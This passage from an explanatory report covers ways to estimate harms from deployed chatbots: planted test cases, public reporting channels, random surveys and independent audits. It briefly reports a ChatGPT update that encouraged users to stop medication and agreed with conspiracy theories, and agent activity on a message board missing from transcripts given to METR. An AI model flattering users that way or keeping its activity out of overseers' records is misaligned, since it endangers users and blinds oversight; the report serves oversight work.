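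The Georgia cancer study used this design on medical records. Anthropic's Clio is the closest equivalent for chatbots. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that sorts a batch of conversations into groups and has Anthropic's model Claude label them. Clio can reveal unexpected kinds of use, but Anthropic runs it, and it describes how people use Claude rather than estimating harm.

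### Planting known cases

Testers can estimate the log's completeness without a survey by posing as users, creating cases that ought to be in the log, and later checking how many the company recorded. If the company recorded 20 of 50 planted cases, the log would seem to be 40% complete. In that case, 5,000 logged cases would imply a total of 12,500, with an interval of about 9,300 to 18,100.

This interval assumes that the company catches planted and real cases equally often. Testers may write more explicit messages than people in distress do, which would make the planted cases easier to catch. If the company caught only 25% of real cases, the true total would be 20,000, above the top of the interval. Testers could reduce the difference by copying the wording of real conversations that users donated, including vague ones.

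The company could also learn to recognise the testers, for instance because their accounts were new or paid for with the same card. It could then log every planted case and still miss as many real ones as before. Planted cases work best for events that testers can reproduce fully, such as an unauthorised refund by an AI agent. Nobody can ethically plant an injury, so for physical harm testers can check only whether the company notices the conversation or complaint.

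New York City has used decoys in this way to estimate how many people its annual count of rough sleepers misses. AI companies use red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but Dai and colleagues note that it often happens before release. Red-teaming also tests whether the model fails, whereas planted cases test whether the company records the failure.

### Reporting channels outside the company

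Dai and colleagues propose public reporting channels that gather reports about a particular AI system directly from the people affected and look for patterns among them. A government, a non-profit or an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, could run one. Their examples include the American vaccine reporting system, where an unusual number of reports about one side effect leads to further investigation. As of June 2026, they knew of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

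Even informal complaints can expose problems that a company missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was easy to turn into a popular post. They want a dedicated reporting channel because a failure that affects only a few people and is less amusing to read about might never attract attention.

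A channel can show that a type of harm exists and sometimes that it is becoming more common, but its reports are not a random sample. Someone who complains to a regulator has probably complained to the company too, so θ between the channel and the log is likely above 1, which would make the two-list estimate too low. The company has little control over reports once people submit them, but it can affect who submits them, for example by directing users to its own complaint form and never mentioning the public one.

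A random survey makes the reports much more useful. Researchers can merge the log, the channel and any press reports into one list, even if these sources are dependent on each other, and compare it with the survey. In the chatbot example, suppose the channel adds 1,000 cases that the company missed. The merged list then has 6,000 cases, and the survey should find, on average, 28 cases that are not on it. The estimated total is 6,000 + 28 / 0.002, or 20,000 again, with a slightly narrower interval.

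Incident reporting can be close to complete in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American regulator. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. Chatbot users have no training in reporting incidents and no professional habit of doing so, so a new channel for them would probably miss a far larger share of harms.

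### Getting access to the records

All of these designs except the public channel and a survey without matching require some cooperation from the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits by independent experts with secure access to confidential information. The audits would cover the most advanced AI developers and assess risks such as AI systems facilitating self-harm. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read sensitive records on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or use AI to summarise material they could not see directly.

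The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more access and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Estimating harm from a company's log requires at least the second level, because auditors who rely on the company to choose the conversations cannot be sure that the sample is random.

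These audits would mainly check a company's claims and safety practices. Auditors with that access could also draw a random sample of conversations and publish an estimate of harm, but only if someone added this to their instructions. An auditor who depends on the company for future paid work may hesitate to publish a high estimate. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, restricting moves between auditors and AI companies, and finding other ways to pay for audits.

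They also want serious incidents to trigger a new review. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows how access after an incident can help. METR checked the first transcripts against the agents' message board and found that most of the relevant activity was missing, which the transcripts alone would not have revealed. OpenAI then supplied more.

But OpenAI could have refused to provide either the transcripts or the message board. An agreement made before an incident could require the company to preserve both records and let the auditors copy them directly.
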